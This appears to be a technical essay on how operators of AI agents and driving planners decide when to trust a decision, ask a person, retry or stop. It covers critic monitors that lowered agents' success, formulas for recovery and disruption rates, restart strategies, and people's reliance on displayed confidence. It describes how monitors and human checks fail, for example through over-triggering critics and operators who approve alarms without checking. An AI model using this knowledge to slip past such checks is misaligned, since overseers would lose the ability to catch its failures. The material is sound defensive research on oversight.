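Most of the experiments used token probabilities. With black-box access, an operator would have to sample each scene hundreds of times to measure a probability near 1 percent. Sampling 1,000 scenes 300 times each would take 300,000 answers and cost $300 at a tenth of a cent per answer. The forecast would still apply only to traffic like that in the tests, so an operator could not use scenes recorded in summer to predict how the planner will drive in snow.

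## Deciding whether to trust, stop or ask

After estimating the risk of a lane change from repeated answers, a plan validator or earlier tests, an operator still has to choose what the car does next. Trusting a decision means letting the car carry it out when it could do something else. Whether to trust it depends on the risk, how much harm a failure would do, and the alternatives.

People also use "trust" to mean a planner's trustworthiness, which is roughly how often its decisions turn out well, or a person's feeling of trust towards the planner. A generally trustworthy planner can still propose a merge that the operator should block, and a passenger can feel safe with a planner that often fails. *Learning to Trust* (2026), citing Lee and See (2004), uses "appropriate reliance" to mean knowing when to accept a system's recommendations and when to reject them.

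### The price of a question

Suppose a failure is a loss of 100 units, asking a person is a loss of 5, and the person always chooses correctly. If a decision fails with probability *p*, the average loss from acting on it is 100*p*. This is more than 5 when *p* exceeds 5 percent, so the car should ask when the risk is above that threshold. Lin and colleagues trace this rule to Chow (1970). The threshold depends only on the losses, so it is the same for every planner.

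Asking is worth less if the person also makes mistakes. With a 2 percent error rate, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 2 = 7, and the threshold for asking rises to 7 percent. On the entry ramp, the person may be no better than the car's planner at predicting what the other driver will do. If both would fail 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is 20 from acting and 25 from asking. The car should therefore ask when the person's help would reduce the expected loss from mistakes by more than the question adds, which may not be when the planner is least certain.

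The risk threshold for acting is lower when a good alternative is available. Suppose a crash counts as a loss of 100, and the car can stay behind the slow truck with a loss of 2 for the delay and a remaining crash risk of 0.1 percent. Staying has an expected loss of 2.1. A merge with a 4 percent crash risk has an expected loss of 4, so it is not risky enough to justify asking a question, but staying behind the truck is still better.

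These thresholds apply to true risks, so using them with badly calibrated scores makes the car act or ask at the wrong risks. If the scores are a quarter of the true risks, like the detector's scores in the first section, a threshold of 5 percent lets the car act on true risks of up to 20 percent. If the scores are twice the true risks, the same threshold makes the car start asking at a true risk of 2.5 percent, where asking loses 5 and acting loses an average of 2.5.

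An operator with past cases can skip calibration and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. For the ten decisions in the first section, an alarm at 0.10 leads to five questions, which cost 25. An alarm at 0.15 leads to three questions and a missed failure, which cost 115. Setting a real threshold takes far more than ten decisions, but the method is the same.

### A critic that made agents worse

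The calculation so far assumes that stepping in never turns a good decision into a bad one. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Intervention Paradox* on agents that work through a task step by step. They trained a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict whether a run would fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA (the question set from the section on whole runs) and GAIA (a set of tasks for general assistants). The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen.

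They then let the critic interrupt three agents, up to three times per run, when it put the chance of failure above 60 percent. In one version, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the system kept the action but warned the agent that the action might lead to failure. The researchers ran each version with and without calibrating the critic's scores, making four variants. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

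| Tasks | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
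| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even with the best variant for each agent, the change ranged from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 2.8. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, the simulated household, where the agents nearly always failed without it.

The evidence for harm is much stronger than the evidence for benefit. MiniMax's losses on HotPotQA are far larger than chance would explain. Qwen's gain of 2.8 points on ALFWorld is smaller than the 4 points the test could reliably detect, and it comes from the best of four variants. Its p-value of 0.014 appears to be uncorrected and is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold that a standard correction for four variants would set.

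In every HotPotQA run that the critic spoiled, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one, Qwen immediately gave the correct year that a variety show began, 1974, but answered 2004 after three interruptions and a long search. MiniMax often used up its steps without answering, and its share of runs with no answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent.

Part of the problem was that the critic intervened too often. In one set of 100 questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without the critic, but the critic intervened at least three times in 78 runs. It therefore repeatedly interrupted Qwen on at least 36 questions that Qwen could answer alone. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 did not make 60 percent a sensible threshold, and part of that score may come from recognising hard questions rather than runs that were failing.

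No threshold between 40 and 90 percent brought Qwen back to its 57 percent on HotPotQA. Better prediction would have helped only a little. If the system had interrupted only the runs that would otherwise fail, the three agents would have gained between 4.0 and 7.7 points.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with three rates. The failure rate without the critic is *p*. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of those failures that turn into successes with the critic. The disruption rate, *d*, is the share of successes that turn into failures. Then

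change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

which is positive when *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*).

They recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot before deployment. In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89 percent of the time without the critic. The recovery rate was about 12 percent and the disruption rate about 56 percent, so the threshold was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82 percent. The failure rate was above this threshold, so the rule predicted a gain. Undoing the last action gained 4.7 points in the pilot but only 2.1 in the full run of 202 tasks.

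The study's text sometimes mixes up rates and counts. It states that *d*/*r* is below 1 wherever the critic helped, but in the pilot *d* was 56% and *r* was 12%, a ratio of almost 5. The statement is true if *d* and *r* are counts of runs. The pilot's percentages fit 150 runs, three per task, of which 16 succeeded and 134 failed without the critic. On those counts, the critic disrupted 9 of the 16 successes and recovered 16 of the 134 failures, a net gain of 7 runs. An operator who compared only the rates would have rejected an intervention that helped.

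These counts are also too small to establish much. If the critic had no effect and each changed run was equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23 percent of the time. Some runs would change outcome even without a critic, because the agent samples its actions. A pilot should therefore include a second set of runs without the critic to measure this variation.

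The rule also counts a recovery and a disruption as equally important, which is wrong for driving. Suppose that blocking a merge prevents half of the crashes and needlessly delays half of the merges that would have gone well. With *r* and *d* both at 50 percent, the rule allows blocking only when a crash is more likely than not. If a crash costs 100 and a delay costs 1, blocking pays when

*p* × 0.5 × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 1

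which is true for any risk above about 1 percent. A highway driver that rarely fails can therefore still benefit from frequent interventions, as long as the fallback causes delays and not new crashes.

### Repairs and restarts that worked

Dubey got much better results from checks that almost never interrupt a correct run. In tasks where an agent had to gather figures and report a total, a program recalculated the total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. When a check failed, the system returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and told it which check had failed. This recovered 45 percent of 55 wrong runs, while rerunning the agent from the same point without a hint recovered 16 percent. Over all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52 to 73 percent.

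The checks flagged no correct runs, so the disruption rate was zero. That makes the threshold zero too, so any recovery is a gain. With only about 60 correct runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 5 percent. The method also requires an answer that a program can recalculate. For the highway driver, the nearest equivalent is a validator that rejects "merge left" and reports that there is no lane to the left.

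Partway through a task, a coding agent rarely has an answer that a program can verify. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small monitor that needs only black-box access because it reads the task and the agent's recent steps. When the monitor predicts failure, the system starts a new run with the same model. They compared starting from scratch with giving the new run access to the old run's code edits, which the agent could inspect, use or ignore.

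The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B on 100 tasks with five runs each. The monitor flagged 194 of the 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. The counts and thresholds are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Start from scratch | Offer the old edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures recovered | 23 of 114 (20.2%) | 33 of 114 (28.9%) |
| Successes lost | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 7 of 80 (8.8%) |
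| Failure rate needed among flagged runs | 58% | 23% |
| Change in success rate | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The failure rate among flagged runs was 59 percent, barely above the threshold for starting from scratch and far above the threshold for offering the old edits. The monitor was the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the better fallback. The extra tokens also matter, because an operator could use them for more attempts at other tasks.

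Stopping a run without a good way to restart it is worthwhile only if the monitor is far more accurate than the early ones that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) resumed failed coding runs from many intermediate points, about 331 times per run, to estimate the chance of success from each point. A restart makes sense once a new run limited to the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than the current one. Restarting at that point would have raised expected success from 44 to 57 percent.

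An operator can't resume a live run hundreds of times, and a language-model judge was a poor substitute. Restarting at the step a judge marked as the first mistake lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points. At 67 percent of the marked steps tested, the agent's chance of success did not drop. GPT-6 Astra also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

### Advice during a run

Advice can help or harm a coding agent, depending on which model gives it and which receives it. Wang, Lyu and colleagues also tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 corrects a coding agent as it works. The corrections raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2 points.

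In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to give advice that helps an agent succeed, rather than to predict failure. During training, the critic wrote several pieces of advice at the same point in a run, the agent continued from that point after each one, and the critic earned a reward when the agent succeeded. After training, the agent chose when to ask the critic for advice, up to three times per run.

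On ALFWorld, advice from the trained critic raised a small Qwen agent's success rate from 23.8 to 49.7 percent. Advice from the same critic before training lowered it to 20.2 percent. A critic trained on questions also helped larger models answer similar questions, but one version reduced Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on a web-search task from 48.8 to 44.5 percent. Operators therefore still need to run a pilot on their own tasks, even with a trained critic.

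A safer use of extra computation may be to finish several runs and then choose the best. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that always choosing the better of two finished runs would gain 6.7 to 11.0 points on HotPotQA, more than perfectly timed interventions would. But in a small trial on questions where one run succeeded and the other failed, their critic picked the right run in only 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. For driving, comparing complete runs also requires a simulator.

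### When each fallback is available

An alarm is only useful if the system can do something better than continue. The main options for the highway driver need different things.

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is unavailable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer controller | a conventional controller that can take over from the current position and speed | it depends on the same faulty sensor, or no safe manoeuvre remains |
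| Question to a person | an attentive person who has useful information and enough time | the danger is seconds away, or the person sees only the planner's description |
| Retry | time for another answer and a reason to expect a different one | the car has already acted, the planner repeats its error, or a tool is broken |
| Stop | a safe state in which to stop | the car is in moving traffic, or a half-finished action would cause harm |

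A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres before a person who needs five seconds to understand the situation can take over. Asking that person therefore works better for choosing an exit a kilometre ahead than for a merge already under way. A booking agent can stop before payment with almost no harm, but stopping between cancelling the old ticket and buying the new one could leave the customer without a ticket.

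Two situations with the same risk can require different responses. Suppose a car has a 10 percent risk of collision, either before a merge or halfway through one. Before the merge, it can stay in its lane, but halfway through, returning to the old lane may be more dangerous than continuing. Lin and colleagues describe a better basis for the decision, which they call intervention advantage. It measures how much an intervention would improve the outcome at that moment. The operator should choose an intervention only if this advantage outweighs the intervention's drawbacks.

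Intervention advantage is hard to estimate because the operator sees the outcome of only one choice. A simulator can run both choices from the same starting point. Some guarantees leave the operator to estimate the advantage. *Learn then Bet* (2026), for example, limits how often its monitoring rules interrupt a run by mistake, but its guarantee doesn't cover how an interruption affects the rest of the run. Its example responses include returning the best result so far, handing the task to a stronger model and requiring a different next action.

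If the planner is unsure what the user wants, the best question is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty. For example, asking "Do you need the next exit?" may settle whether to overtake a truck or stay behind it. Lin and colleagues describe agents that ask only if the expected reduction in uncertainty is worth interrupting the user.

An operator can also remove dangerous options before the run starts. A booking agent might be allowed to search for tickets but not cancel them, and a driving model might not be allowed to change lanes near roadworks. This is cruder than judging each decision, but it still limits the damage when the risk scores are wrong.

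### What people do with a warning

When the planner falls back on asking a person, the outcome depends on how that person responds to its advice and displayed confidence. People can learn to correct for bad confidence scores. *Learning to Trust* tested displayed confidence that was too high, too low or reversed (higher confidence meant lower accuracy), and participants became more accurate over repeated trials in all three conditions. An operator who relies on this learning needs to show people how past decisions turned out, and a planner update that changes the scores could make their corrections wrong.

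Showing people a model's confidence does not by itself improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which showing confidence helped people match their trust to the model's performance but was not enough to improve joint decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to an AI's answer, and the effect of confidence varied substantially with the quality of the explanation.

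Good-sounding explanations can lead people to trust wrong answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right from wrong. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), earlier research found that people notice inconsistent answers more readily than incorrect ones. A planner that repeats the same error in fluent prose would therefore mislead both people and detectors based on repeated sampling.

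People can also rely on a system too much after seeing it fail, or too little from the start. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that feedback that a model was consistently unhelpful reduced reliance on its advice to about chance only among people who were already very confident in their own answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. An operator therefore can't assume that a person who makes the final choice will correct the planner's mistakes.

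These experiments concern advice and displayed confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of frequent alarms. The threshold for asking makes frequent false alarms likely. If the car asks whenever the risk exceeds 5 percent, a decision just above the threshold would have gone well 19 times out of 20. After enough false alarms, a person may start approving these decisions without checking them.

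That would change the threshold. Suppose the person catches only half of the failures the car refers to them. With the original figures, the expected loss is 5 + 50*p* if the car asks and still 100*p* if it acts without asking, so the car should ask only when the risk exceeds 10 percent. If the person approves everything, asking is never worthwhile. The operator can measure what share of failures the person catches by mixing recorded decisions with known failures into the questions in a simulator.
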